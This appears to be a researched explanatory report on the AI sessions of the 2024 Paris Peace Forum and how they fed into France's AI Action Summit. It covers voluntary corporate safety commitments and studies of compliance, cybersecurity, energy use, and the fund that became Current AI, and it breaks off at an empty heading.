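# The 2024 Paris Peace Forum and its AI sessions before the AI Action Summit

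## What was the 2024 Paris Peace Forum, and why was AI on its programme?

The Paris Peace Forum is a French non-profit association that brings together governments, companies, charities and researchers once a year to discuss global governance, the rules and institutions through which countries deal with problems that cross borders. It held its seventh annual meeting in Paris on 10–13 November 2024. Three months later, on 10–11 February 2025, France hosted the AI Action Summit, the third in a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence, and the Forum used part of its November programme to prepare for it. Most of the record of the November meeting comes from the Forum itself, so its claims about its own importance need checking against other sources where they exist.

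### Who founded the Forum, and who pays for it

The association dates from 9 March 2018. Institut Montaigne's *Paris Peace Forum* lists six founders: the French Foreign Ministry, the university Sciences Po, two French think tanks (Institut Montaigne itself and the international relations institute IFRI) and two foundations, the German Körber-Stiftung and the Mo Ibrahim Foundation, which works on governance in Africa. The initiative came from the French state. President Emmanuel Macron initiated the meeting, according to Körber-Stiftung's *Paris Peace Forum*, and the Forum's first chair, the historian Justin Vaïsse, was then running the Foreign Ministry's planning centre, according to the French Embassy in New Zealand's *The Paris Peace Forum* (2018). Vaïsse later led the association as director general until June 2026.

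Half of the Forum's founders had left by the end of 2024. Körber-Stiftung ended its commitment in February 2023, and IFRI and Institut Montaigne withdrew the following year. The Paris Peace Forum's *2024 Activity Report* (2025) lists sixteen members, among them the French, German, Spanish and Kenyan governments, the European Commission, Open Society Foundations and Microsoft. Eleven of them sit on an executive committee that shapes the programme of the annual meeting and decides on partnerships and new members. France and Microsoft both have seats, so the government about to host the summit and a company with a large commercial interest in how governments treat AI each had a formal say in the programme. The Forum describes itself as independent on its *Governance* page, and one seat out of eleven does not give a member control. Still, their role is relevant when the Forum presents itself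 as a neutral convener.

The Forum's income in 2024 was about €7.5 million, from members' contributions, partnerships and French public subsidies. Foundations and philanthropists supplied the largest share, 31%. By region, European contributors accounted for 44% and North American ones for 38%.

A meeting of this kind cannot bind anyone, but it can produce texts that governments and companies choose to sign, coalitions they choose to join, and publicity for projects that need partners or money. The Paris Peace Forum's *Our vision*, for example, credits the first edition with the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace (a set of principles for behaviour online), a business coalition on inclusive growth and a declaration on information and democracy. French diplomats call this way of working "polylateralism". The French Embassy in New Zealand's *Wanted by the Paris Peace Forum* describes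 it as bringing a variety of actors together to find practical solutions for goods that all countries share, and names the regulation of AI as one example. Between meetings, the association runs policy programmes and mentors ten selected projects a year. Whether a November session leads to anything depends on people with budgets and legal authority, most of whom work outside the Forum.

### The 2024 edition

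The theme was "Wanted: A Functioning Global Order". Americans had elected Donald Trump to a second term less than a week earlier, and the UN climate conference COP29 opened in Baku on the same day as the main programme. The Paris Peace Forum's press release *Despite Tough Geopolitical Crosswinds, Global Leaders Advance on AI Governance* (2024) opens with Trump's election before turning to AI. Much of the programme also focused on geopolitics, with panels on Ukraine, Sudan, Israel and Palestine, and the global effects of the US election.

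The main day was 11 November, at the Palais de Chaillot, opposite the Eiffel Tower. The Forum counted about 1,400 participants and 157 speakers from 44 countries, in 34 sessions across five stages and rooms. The timetable in the Paris Peace Forum's *The program* shows that the 34 include the closing cocktail. That evening, Macron hosted a smaller group at the Élysée Palace for a working dinner on the future of multilateralism. Twelve dinners for some 140 people had taken place on 10 November. After the main day, universities, embassies, think tanks and the Forum itself hosted two days of workshops and talks across the city.

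The format was reduced from 2023, when the main sessions ran over two days. The Forum says that Paris had already received too many international gatherings in 2024, with the D-Day commemorations, the Olympic and Paralympic Games and the summit of French-speaking countries, so it decided not to invite heads of state broadly. The only head of state among the speakers was President Nataša Pirc Musar of Slovenia. The association's accounts also show that its income fell by about a third that year, from €11.2 million, and that it spent €2.1 million on the annual event, down from €4.3 million in 2023. The Forum does not link the reduced format to its finances, and the figures alone do not show whether lower income was a reason for the smaller event.

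About half of the speakers (51%) came from Europe, 18% from North America, and 6% each from Africa and Asia. That is a rather lopsided roster for a meeting meant to discuss the AI divide, the gap between countries in access to computing power, data, skills and money for AI. The sessions on AI access did include founders of African AI companies.

### The summit that France was preparing

The British government held the first summit in the series, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and a second followed in Seoul in May 2024. France hosted the third, with India as co-chair, and renamed it the AI Action Summit. In *France's AI Action Summit*, the Washington think tank CSIS interprets the new name as a move away from an exclusive focus on safety and towards adoption, with Macron wanting to convey optimism more than risk management. Vaïsse was more diplomatic in an interview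 at the summit for GZERO Media's *France's AI Action Summit maps a European vision for AI* (2025), saying that France had "a special message in AI" and that Europe had a right to regulate. That article links the new name to a search for balance between innovation and regulation, at a time when European leaders were having second thoughts about how their early AI laws would affect competitiveness.

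Safety became part of one of the AI Action Summit's five themes. France set out the plan for other EU governments in a note, the Council of the European Union's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2024). The themes were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety and security), and global governance. The summit used "public interest AI" to mean data, tools and models built for public benefit and open to many users.

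Macron appointed Anne Bouverot as special envoy in charge of the preparations. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *Anne Bouverot*, she spent two decades at the telecoms company Orange, then headed the mobile operators' association GSMA, and in 2024 co-chaired the commission that wrote France's report on its AI ambitions. Five thematic envoys worked under her. Martin Tisné, who runs the philanthropic initiative AI Collaborative, was envoy for public interest AI, according to AFNU (2025), the French United Nations association. Sana de Courcelles of the International Labour Organization covered the future of work, and Roxanne Varza, director of the Paris start-up campus Station F, covered innovation and culture. Guillaume Poupard, a former head of France's cybersecurity agency, covered trust, and Henri Verdier, the French ambassador for digital affairs, covered global governance. Bouverot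 and all five envoys are on the Forum's list of confirmed guests for November.

Each envoy worked with contact groups of officials, companies, researchers and charities, which had been drafting proposals since the summer. More than 800 people took part in these groups, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025). Organisers around the world also held about 100 "Road to the Summit" events, and the Forum used the same label for its November sessions. These sessions were prominent because they were in Paris and many ministers attended, but they were among many events in a process already five months old.

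### Why the Forum took up AI, and what "coordinator" meant

New technologies had been among the Forum's five subjects from the start, and Vaïsse dates a growing interest in sharing the benefits of AI with poorer countries to 2022. The Paris Peace Forum's *It's A Wrap* (2024) gives a more immediate reason for including AI in the 2024 edition. The UN General Assembly had made progress on AI governance in September, and several foundations, companies and states already had schemes to make AI useful in the Global South. The Forum thought this work needed to continue and grow before February. In its programme for the event, the French development agency AFD (2024) identified the September advances as the Global Digital Compact, an agreement among UN members on digital cooperation, and a report by the UN's advisory body on AI.

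AI was also on the programme because the Forum had a role in the AI Action Summit. *The Forum's Guide to the AI Action Summit* (2025) describes the Forum as a "multi-stakeholder coordinator", charged with making sure that diverse perspectives, especially from the Global South, had a part in the discussions. This role covered the November sessions, events during the summit, and the Call for AI Projects, an open competition for projects to exhibit there.

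Accounts differ on how large a role the Forum played in the summit. The Forum's retrospective page, *The Summit*, describes a "decisive contribution". France's note to the other EU governments assigns the preparation to Bouverot, the thematic envoys, the contact groups and an international steering committee. It mentions the Forum only once, as the organiser of a "solutions space" for public interest AI projects on 10 February. The two accounts could both be accurate, since a short diplomatic note would not list every partner. But the note supports only the claim that the Forum had a specific task at the summit, not the broader claim that it coordinated the participants.

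### The AI programme, day by day

The table lists the main AI events of the seventh edition, including two for which the Forum does not specify a day. Times for 11 November come from the timetable, and the workshop times come from AFD.

| Date and time | Event | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November, evening | "Bridging the AI Divide: Next Steps to Ensure Global Access" | Closed dinner |
| 10 November, evening | "The Implications of the US Election for European Tech Competitiveness", with the consultancy Eurasia Group | Closed dinner |
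| 11 November, 11:30–13:00 | "Trusted AI: First Assessment of Voluntary Corporate Commitments" | Roundtable |
| 11 November, 14:00–14:30 | Anne Bouverot on artificial intelligence | Spotlight |
| 11 November, 14:00–15:00 | "COP29: The challenge of AI to Mitigating CO2 Emissions" | Panel |
| 11 November, 15:00–15:25 | "2024 Insights & Future Trends", with Teresa Hutson of Microsoft | Spotlight |
| 11 November, 15:00–16:15 | "Putting a floor under the AI divide" | Panel |
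| 11 November, 17:45–18:15 | "AI: An anthropological revolution?" | Spotlight |
| 12 November, 09:30–12:30 | Workshop on equal access to AI, with the summit team | Working session |
| 12 November | "Cooperative AI Governance", with Sciences Po | Partner panel |
| Date not given | "Women in AI", with Anne Bouverot, at the Foreign Ministry | Breakfast |
| Date not given | AI and cybersecurity, for 12 participants | Dinner |

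Access to AI was discussed on all three days, first at a closed dinner, then in a 75-minute public panel the next afternoon, and finally at the workshop on 12 November, where the proposals included a fund with the working name "AI Foundation". No other AI topic had this series of sessions. Companies' safety promises were discussed at the roundtable, and energy had one panel, which the Forum listed under climate rather than digital.

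Some of the AI sessions on 11 November overlapped, so no one could attend all of them in full. Bouverot's conversation with Ángel Gurría, the Forum's president and a former head of the OECD, overlapped with the energy panel, and Hutson's slot overlapped with the panel on access. French ministers or envoys spoke in at least four of the six sessions. Microsoft took part in the roundtable, the access panel and Hutson's spotlight. Its speaker on the access panel, Chris Sharrock, also represents the company on the Forum's executive committee.

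The partner events on 12 November were varied. The Sciences Po panel is one of the few with a participants' account. All Tech Is Human, a non-profit network for people working on responsible technology, reports that four panellists from research and AI policy groups discussed common standards and "redlines", and argued for letting several overlapping sets of rules coexist. The Paris Peace Forum's *Day 2 Recap* (2024) describes the same partnership as a meeting for students and young researchers that ended with career advice in small groups. The Forum also mentions discussions that day on AI in Africa, and the Paris Peace Forum's *The Forum's Program* presents a closed session at the summit as their continuation.

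The Forum places the "Women in AI" breakfast and the small dinner on cybersecurity within the seventh edition but doesn't give the day of either. The dinner was meant to prepare security experts for the coming round of AI safety talks.

### How many AI sessions were there?

The Forum's published totals for its AI sessions do not quite agree. Its press release of 11 November 2024 gives "more than ten sessions", while its page on the summit gives 14 over two days. The activity report lists six sessions for 11 November (two panels, a roundtable and three spotlights), and the recap of 12 November adds 11 thematic events on that day, which brings the total to 17.

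The six are the firmest figure, because the timetable has exactly six items with AI in the title. A looser count would add "Tech-Driven Solutions for a Fairer World", a pitch session that, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Sessions*, was to cover AI tools against disinformation. The 11 are harder to pin down. The recap has the Forum organising all of them, yet the activity report credits it with only ten of the 26 thematic events, on every subject, across 12 and 13 November. Most likely the 11 include events that partners ran under the Forum's name. (The total of 26 is itself lower than the recap's "more than 30" for 12 November alone.)

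The 11 thematic events, two panels and roundtable add up to 14 without the three spotlights, which were short stage conversations. The Forum has not explained how it counted, so the match may be a coincidence. "More than ten" fits either total.

On the main day, AI had six of 34 slots, a little under a fifth. On 12 November its share was larger, roughly a third of the thematic events or somewhat more, if the Forum's figure of 11 is right. HEC's *Geopolitical and AI Challenges in an Unstable World* reports that few topics at the Forum generated as much debate as AI. HEC, a Paris business school, had sent 20 students and had just become a Forum partner, so it had a stake in the event, though its article also covers Sudan, Trump and the United Nations at some length.

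## What did its sessions say about company promises, security and energy?

Apart from the talks on access, the Forum's most ambitious AI session was the roundtable "Trusted AI: First Assessment of Voluntary Corporate Commitments", held on the morning of 11 November. It covered the safety and transparency promises that AI companies had made to governments but were not legally bound to keep. According to the Forum's activity report, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon Web Services took part. So did Clara Chappaz, the French minister of state for AI, and people from civil society, international organisations, foundations and universities.

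The Forum wanted the participants to assess the promises in public, then look for ways to align the different sets, put them into practice and update them as the technology changed. It expected the summit to consolidate the results. It is unclear which promises they reviewed, because the activity report refers only to commitments from multilateral negotiations or from companies' talks with regulators. Three sets fit that description: the promises companies made to the White House in 2023, the code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024.

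The Forum does not seem to have published a recording or a written assessment, and no participant's account is known. That is a serious gap for a session billed as a first assessment, because whether the companies brought evidence, whether anyone challenged it, and what the participants concluded cannot be determined. The known evidence on how companies kept their promises comes from other researchers, and nearly all of it is later than the roundtable.

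### What the companies had promised

The White House commitments were the earliest. Seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed in July 2023. Eight more followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, sort the eight commitments under three headings:

- **Product safety:** companies would have their own staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (known as red-teaming), and would share what they learned about risks with governments and each other.
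- **Security:** they would protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy, and would reward outsiders who reported flaws.
- **Public trust:** they would develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and put AI to work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The signatories said they would follow these commitments until regulation covered the same issues. The first version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market.

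The G7's code of conduct, also from 2023, addresses developers of advanced AI, but for more than a year companies had no common way to report on it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, opened an online platform for this only in the week before the summit. Developers answer a fixed set of questions about risk and transparency, and anyone can compare the answers. Hersey (2025) reported in *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears* that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had agreed to file by 15 April 2025. Participants in the November roundtable therefore had no such filings to look at.

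In Seoul, 16 companies made their promises to the British and South Korean governments. Unlike the White House list, this group included firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. The companies agreed to assess risks continuously, to set thresholds for acceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. They also had to publish their policies on severe risks before the Paris summit. In November that deadline was still three months away, so any assessment of the Seoul promises could only have covered work in progress.

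### Did the companies keep them?

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a phrase copied from the original text. For example, the commitment on societal risks became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. The researchers then searched only each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and awarded a point wherever they found enough evidence. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

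These figures reflect what companies disclosed as much as what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company that scored zero may have done the work without disclosing it. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. However, companies have the most reason to keep security work private, and some signatories barely develop models of their own. The scoring can also be generous, since a company earns the point for advancing safety research however little it does. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the poor performance to the design of the promises, which were vague and included no way to check compliance.

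The five companies that the Forum names at its roundtable were all among the study's six highest scorers; the other was Meta. If the Forum's list is complete, only signatories with the best public records took part.

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, published a tracker of the Seoul promises when the deadline passed in February 2025. Ten of the 16 signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six companies received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, summarises the tracker's results as six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly did and six that fell short. The ITU did not check the companies itself, so its figures are not independent evidence. Anyone can check whether a company published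 a policy by the deadline, but the letter grades reflect the judgement of a group that campaigns on the issue.

The deadline fell on the first day of the summit, which had its own panel on voluntary promises that morning. *Voluntary AI Commitments at the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), from the European think tank interface, lists among the panellists a Japanese vice-minister, an academic computer scientist, two people from AI companies and Lisa Soder, an interface researcher. Unlike the Forum's roundtable, this discussion left a public record. Hersey reports that Soder found the newly published policies full of phrases such as "we may decide", and wanted the commitments to have a basis in legislation. Sara Hooker of Cohere, which builds AI for businesses, said that her company had concentrated on privacy, security and languages while others wrote about "sci fi, long-term risks", and wished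 policymakers luck in reconciling the answers. Peter Sarlin of AMD Silo AI thought voluntary promises might fill the gap until laws arrived, but complained that they gave developers one more layer to deal with.

One of the roundtable's aims had been to align the various promises, but the panel suggests that little of this had happened by February. The summit did not go much further. Its Trust in AI track worked on the Seoul commitments, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*. But in the final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), participants only "note the voluntary commitments" from the earlier summits. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said in the Deccan Herald's *Paris Summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* that governments should have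 turned these commitments into requirements to test new systems and share the results.

### Where the promises stand in 2026

Four more companies have joined the original 16 Seoul signatories, and twelve companies have published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored those twelve policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Cohere's low score fits Hooker's description, since the criteria are about catastrophic risk and Cohere had written mostly about other things.

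This is a demanding benchmark, and the researchers' own organisation, SaferAI, helped develop it. They also judged the companies' written policies, which may differ from what the companies do. Comparing companies with each other avoids the first problem. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development, and that some had weakened their policies without a clear justification.

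That trend seems to have continued. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published new grades for nine AI companies, and its reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their systems reached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the panel as calling this "moving the goalposts". It also notes that several of the seven reviewers are prominent advocates on AI risk, and that four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the approach penalises companies that release their models openly.

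Publishing a safety policy is now partly a legal matter. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a policy that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The California fines also apply to commitments the company wrote, so a company that softens its policy reduces what the state can hold it to.

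### Military AI, thresholds and red lines

Companies, not armies, made all these promises. Yi Zeng, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, raised military uses of AI at the Forum. According to HEC, he argued that no single country can lead on AI governance because none has all the answers. China writes separate rules for particular applications, such as generative algorithms and driverless cars, while the EU has one general law. Zeng considers this variety necessary because rules should reflect regional needs. He makes an exception for military AI and catastrophic risks, where he called international coordination "our only safeguard". He said unregulated military systems could threaten all of humanity.

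The distinction is sensible, because a country that regulates driverless cars badly mostly harms its own population, while one that loses control of an AI weapon can also harm other countries. The difficulty is enforcement. HEC says Zeng's remarks set off an intense debate about whether institutions like the United Nations could create enforceable norms, but it records no proposal for how. The boundary between commercial and military AI has also become less clear since then. According to Axios, the 2026 grading report highlights the growing military use of commercial systems, including by companies that once broadly prohibited such work.

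The partner panel at Sciences Po the next day discussed coordination from a technical angle. The speakers were Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval, Tom David of the GPAI Policy Lab, Caroline Lancelot Miltgen of the business school Audencia and Florian Cafiero of the university Paris Sciences et Lettres. According to All Tech Is Human, they wanted countries to agree on clear thresholds, red lines and common standards. A threshold here is a level of capability or risk at which a developer has to act, and a red line is something no one should do.

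The Seoul commitments had let each company set its own thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues' assessment supports the panel's concern about this. Every company assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Some compared their risk with that of competitors, which could lower standards across the industry.

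The overlapping rules that the panellists favoured would form what scholars call a "regime complex", in which the AI summits, the UN, the G7 and the OECD each keep their own instruments and try to make them converge. This is more realistic than a treaty among all the major powers, but it leaves open which body would decide where a red line lies and what would happen to a company or country that crossed it. The panellists also asked for more people from the social sciences, civil society and the Global South in these discussions.

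### From a dinner for twelve to a cybersecurity network

Of the subjects in this section, AI and cybersecurity had the clearest follow-up, though the Forum's work on it began before November 2024. In *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) trace that work to a roundtable at the Forum's 2023 edition and another during the UN General Assembly in September 2024. The closed dinner for 12 followed in November. That month the Forum also launched the Strategic Foresight Hub, under the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, to bring cybersecurity expertise into AI safety governance.

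The Hub brought together security companies such as Palo Alto Networks and Trend Micro, along with Microsoft, Google Cloud, INTERPOL, the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR and several American universities. They held five workshops between December and February. The Forum also surveyed 50 people from 20 countries, most of them in Europe and North America.

Rice and Lindsey Curtet wrote up the results. They conclude that AI was unlikely, at least in the short term, to change the basic nature of cyberattacks. Attackers would have the same aims and targets, but they could work faster and strike more often, and less skilled people could join in. Their main recommendation is therefore that governments first check whether existing cybersecurity rules can cover the new risks, and write new ones only for severe risks that the old rules cannot handle. They offer a five-step method for deciding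 this. They also argue that AI governance focuses too much on developers and too little on people who misuse their systems, and they favour mandatory incident reporting.

Microsoft, Trend Micro and WithSecure helped fund this work and contributed to it. All three have a commercial interest in one of its conclusions, that wider use of AI in cyber defence would significantly reduce the risk. The conclusion may still be right, but the Hub was not a disinterested panel. The reasoning also assumes that attacks will stay similar in kind, which was a judgement about the systems of early 2025.

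On 11 February 2025 the Forum presented the preliminary findings at a 90-minute roundtable in the Hôtel de la Marine, on the sidelines of the summit. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) described the main lesson as the need for "urgent, coordinated action" on AI-driven cyber risks, but named no government or company that agreed to act as a result.

The work continued at the Forum's next edition in October 2025, where the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and New Zealand's former prime minister Jacinda Ardern discussed how to govern adversarial uses of AI, according to UNIDIR's *What risks will artificial general intelligence and the race for tech domination* (2025). In July 2026 the Paris Peace Forum (2026) launched INTAiC, the Integrated Network for Trusted AI in Cyberspace. The network is meant to collect evidence of AI misuse from companies, researchers and public bodies using a common method, and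 to help more countries assess the hacking abilities of advanced models. Its contributors include Microsoft and WithSecure, both members of the original Hub, and Tom David's GPAI Policy Lab co-leads a workstream.

The Paris Peace Forum (2026) says in the network's white paper that the network builds on consultations held since 2024. The overlap in subject and membership makes that credible. The Forum planned to present the first results at its ninth edition, on 10–11 November 2026.

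### AI's energy use

The Forum's energy panel discussed the electricity AI consumes and how AI might help cut emissions. The speakers were Mary Burce Warlick, deputy head of the International Energy Agency; Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO; Olga Givernet, the French energy minister; Marjeta Jager of the European Commission; and Fatih Balyeli, who runs the computing company Exaion. Ramos and Jager also sat on the Forum's committees.

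The only recorded views on energy are those of Ramos and Givernet, in HEC's article. Ramos made at least some of her remarks in an interview rather than on stage. "AI is a glutton for energy", she said, but she wanted to use AI to tackle environmental problems, for example by managing water better or predicting climate patterns. Givernet called for a "principle of frugality", with more efficient models and data centres whose waste heat could be used. In HEC's account, neither gave a figure for how much energy AI consumes or how much these measures might save.

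Three months later, at the summit, France launched the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI with the UN Environment Programme and the ITU. Its members are governments, companies and research organisations, and one of its main aims is to develop common methods for measuring AI's environmental effects. That aim complements Givernet's request, because a government needs an agreed way to measure whether a model or a data centre is frugal.

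The similarity does not show that the panel led to the coalition. The French government took part in both and would have had reasons to pursue the subject without the Forum. The Forum's account of its work at the summit covers its events on Africa, children and cybersecurity but does not mention the coalition.

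## What did its talks on access to AI have to do with Current AI?

At a workshop on 12 November, participants discussed setting up a fund called the "AI Foundation" to share AI resources more widely. Three months later, at the summit, governments, companies and charities launched Current AI, which had much the same purpose and an announced $400 million in funding. The two funds are very probably connected, since the French government and Martin Tisné worked on access to AI before, during and after the Forum. It is much less clear that the Forum's talks changed the plan, because France had been collecting proposals since June.

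### The panel on the AI divide

The public part of the discussion was the panel "Putting a floor under the AI divide", on the afternoon of 11 November. The Forum names nine speakers for the 75-minute session. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, spoke for public institutions. Tisné, Vilas Dhar of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and Brad Tytel of the Gates Foundation came from philanthropy. Chris Sharrock represented Microsoft, and Tanuja Randery Amazon Web Services. The other two run AI companies with African roots: Kate Kallot of Amini, in Nairobi, and Karim Beguir of InstaDeep, which began in Tunis.

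The Paris Peace Forum's summary of the discussion is very general and does not record what Beguir, Gill, Dhar or the company representatives individually argued. According to the summary, the speakers all stressed that developing countries need joint efforts to obtain the infrastructure and skills to use AI for the UN's development goals. None of the speakers had a reason to disagree. Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud computing, so a programme to expand infrastructure in poorer countries could also bring them customers.

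Kallot's views are recorded in more detail because HEC quoted her at length. She called the belief that Africa lacks AI talent false and harmful. She said innovation there starts with start-ups, hackathons and communities working on local problems, and that these developers lack "access to compute infrastructure, data, and funding". If she is right, a fund should give its money to people who are already building things, whereas a shortage of skills would call for training. She also said that African developers don't need top-down solutions, which was awkward because the meeting was about to discuss a global fund.

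Tisné had a different diagnosis. At the Forum, he praised the ten projects in its Scale-Up Program and said, "There's no shortage of good projects." He thought the problem was fragmentation, with too many initiatives achieving less because they worked in isolation. On the panel, he urged the participants to continue their joint work and expand it before February. The two diagnoses are compatible, but Kallot's suggests giving priority to paying local developers directly, while Tisné's favors a central body that connects projects and gives them shared resources. Current AI looks more like a response to the problem Tisné described.

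An hour before the panel, Anne Bouverot discussed AI's effects on society with Ángel Gurría. The Forum reports only that they stressed the need for stronger multilateral governance, so that advances in AI benefit everyone, particularly underserved regions. That fits Bouverot's emphasis for the summit as a whole.

### The workshop of 12 November

The following morning the Forum and the summit team held a three-hour workshop on equal access to AI. It brought together governments, international organisations, philanthropies, academics, civil society groups, large technology companies and entrepreneurs from the Global South.

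The only evidence that they discussed an AI Foundation is one sentence in the Forum's activity report. It says that, ahead of the discussions at the summit, participants in a roundtable on "AI accessibility" explored creating such a foundation "to democratize resources". Elsewhere the report describes the three-hour workshop without mentioning the foundation. The roundtable and the workshop are almost certainly the same event, because their subject and dates match.

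The report is dated March 2025, a month after Current AI's launch, but the Forum probably drafted the sentence in late 2024. In the surrounding text, the Forum refers to the summit as still to come, and in another passage it expects a jury to choose projects "before the end of the year".

The sentence leaves out details that would help measure the workshop's influence: who proposed the foundation, how much money they had in mind, whether anyone objected, and whether the participants agreed on anything. It is also unclear whether the summit team arrived with a proposal or the idea came up during the workshop.

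### From "AI Foundation" to Current AI

The known steps, in order, are these:

- **June 2024:** The summit's contact groups began drafting proposals. The one on public interest AI had more than 200 members and met three times over the following months.
- **12 November:** Participants in the workshop explored the AI Foundation. No earlier public use of that name is known.
- **26 November:** France's note to other EU governments listed "an innovative global platform" for building AI skills and capacity as one of three possible main results of the summit. Other schemes would supply computing power or expertise. The note did not use the name AI Foundation.
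- **30 January 2025:** A draft of the summit's statement announced a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator". The draft became public through Transformer's *Leaked*, an article in a newsletter on AI policy.
- **The week before the summit:** Transformer also relayed a report by Politico, which had obtained a leaked slide deck about an AI Foundation. Governments, companies and philanthropies would fund it.
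- **9 February:** Ten technology executives and investors published an open letter calling for "public goods" in AI.
- **11 February:** The partners launched Current AI.

Each of these steps is documented, but most of the connections between them are inferred. None of the documents states outright that the AI Foundation became Current AI, so that link is inferred from their similarities. Both were to draw on governments, companies and philanthropies. The slide deck listed three flagship projects: linguistic diversity, tools for trust and safety, and a "global media trust" through which news organisations could negotiate collectively with AI companies. The first two were among Current AI's focus areas at its launch. The media trust was not, although Current AI did plan to widen access to media data. Both plans were for the same summit, so it seems unlikely that the AI Foundation was a separate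 project that disappeared.

The platform in the draft statement is probably part of the same plan. Its stated purpose was to reduce fragmentation between public and private initiatives, which is what Tisné had called for in November. The draft gave it a very broad remit, covering data, models, openness, audits, computing power, talent and finance. Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, called the platform "promising" in an otherwise scathing article about the draft.

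The open letter was part of Current AI's launch rather than an independent demand. Kahn (2025) reported in *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter* that the signatories wanted publicly accessible datasets that protect privacy, incentives for smaller open models, and more research on how AI affects schools, healthcare and care at home. Current AI then listed the signatories among its "champions". Some also had a business interest in the proposals. Hugging Face runs a marketplace for AI models, and Mistral, whose chief executive signed, releases some of its models openly.

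The workshop could have produced the idea of a global platform, but the timing makes this doubtful. The contact groups had been at work for five months before the workshop, and only two weeks after it France was presenting a global platform to other governments as a possible headline result. A government could move that quickly on a new proposal, but it seems more likely that the platform was already under discussion and that the summit team used the workshop to test it on possible funders and users. The workshop may still have changed the details, but showing this would require a version of the plan from before 12 November, and none is known.

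### What the partners launched

The founding announcement, Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership to promote public interest AI* (2025), describes a $400 million investment without breaking it down by funder. The core partners were the French government, Google, Salesforce, AI Collaborative, and the Ford, MacArthur and McGovern foundations. France's share was €100 million, or roughly a quarter, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind is building AI’s ‘public option’*. A second group of "supporters", including Hugging Face, Instacart and the Japanese company Sakana AI, probably promised less.

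Chile, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland joined France as partners. They committed to supporting the partnership and promoting AI in the public interest, but the announcement doesn't mention money from any of them. Tisné argued for such a broad coalition by saying that countries other than the United States and China are "more in the same boat" than they think (Kahn, 2025, *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation to support public interest AI*). Kahn also reports that the new body hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years, of which the $400 million was 16%.

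Current AI set out to work in three areas:

- **Data:** making valuable, locally relevant datasets available in fields such as media, healthcare and education.
- **Openness:** supporting open standards and tools, so that people can use AI technologies and adapt them.
- **Accountability:** developing ways to audit AI systems, make them more transparent and involve the public.

The partners described the third area slightly differently. The joint announcement promises "public engagement", while the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* promises "public oversight". Oversight is the stronger commitment because it implies that the public can hold someone to account.

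Tisné told Kahn that the bottleneck in creating public goods in AI was data, not computing power. Much of the data needed to study cancer or analyse government policy, for example, isn't on the internet. Governments often hold it in a form that outsiders cannot easily use, and sometimes they could create datasets that companies cannot. Tisné therefore expected many of the projects to build new public datasets, with safeguards for security and privacy. He also wanted to support small models made for specific purposes, which use less energy and are easier for their developers to check for bias.

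Tisné's diagnosis seems to conflict with what Kallot said in November, when she put computing infrastructure first on her list. They may both be right, because they were describing different problems. A consortium with government backing can probably find enough computing power to train a small model but may lack good data, while a start-up in Nairobi may lack both. If Current AI spends its money according to Tisné's diagnosis, it will leave part of Kallot's problem to someone else. Computing power is not one of the three areas, although the draft statement of 30 January had included it in the platform's remit and Macron promised at the launch that Current AI would give its partners access to it.

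### Who was involved at both ends

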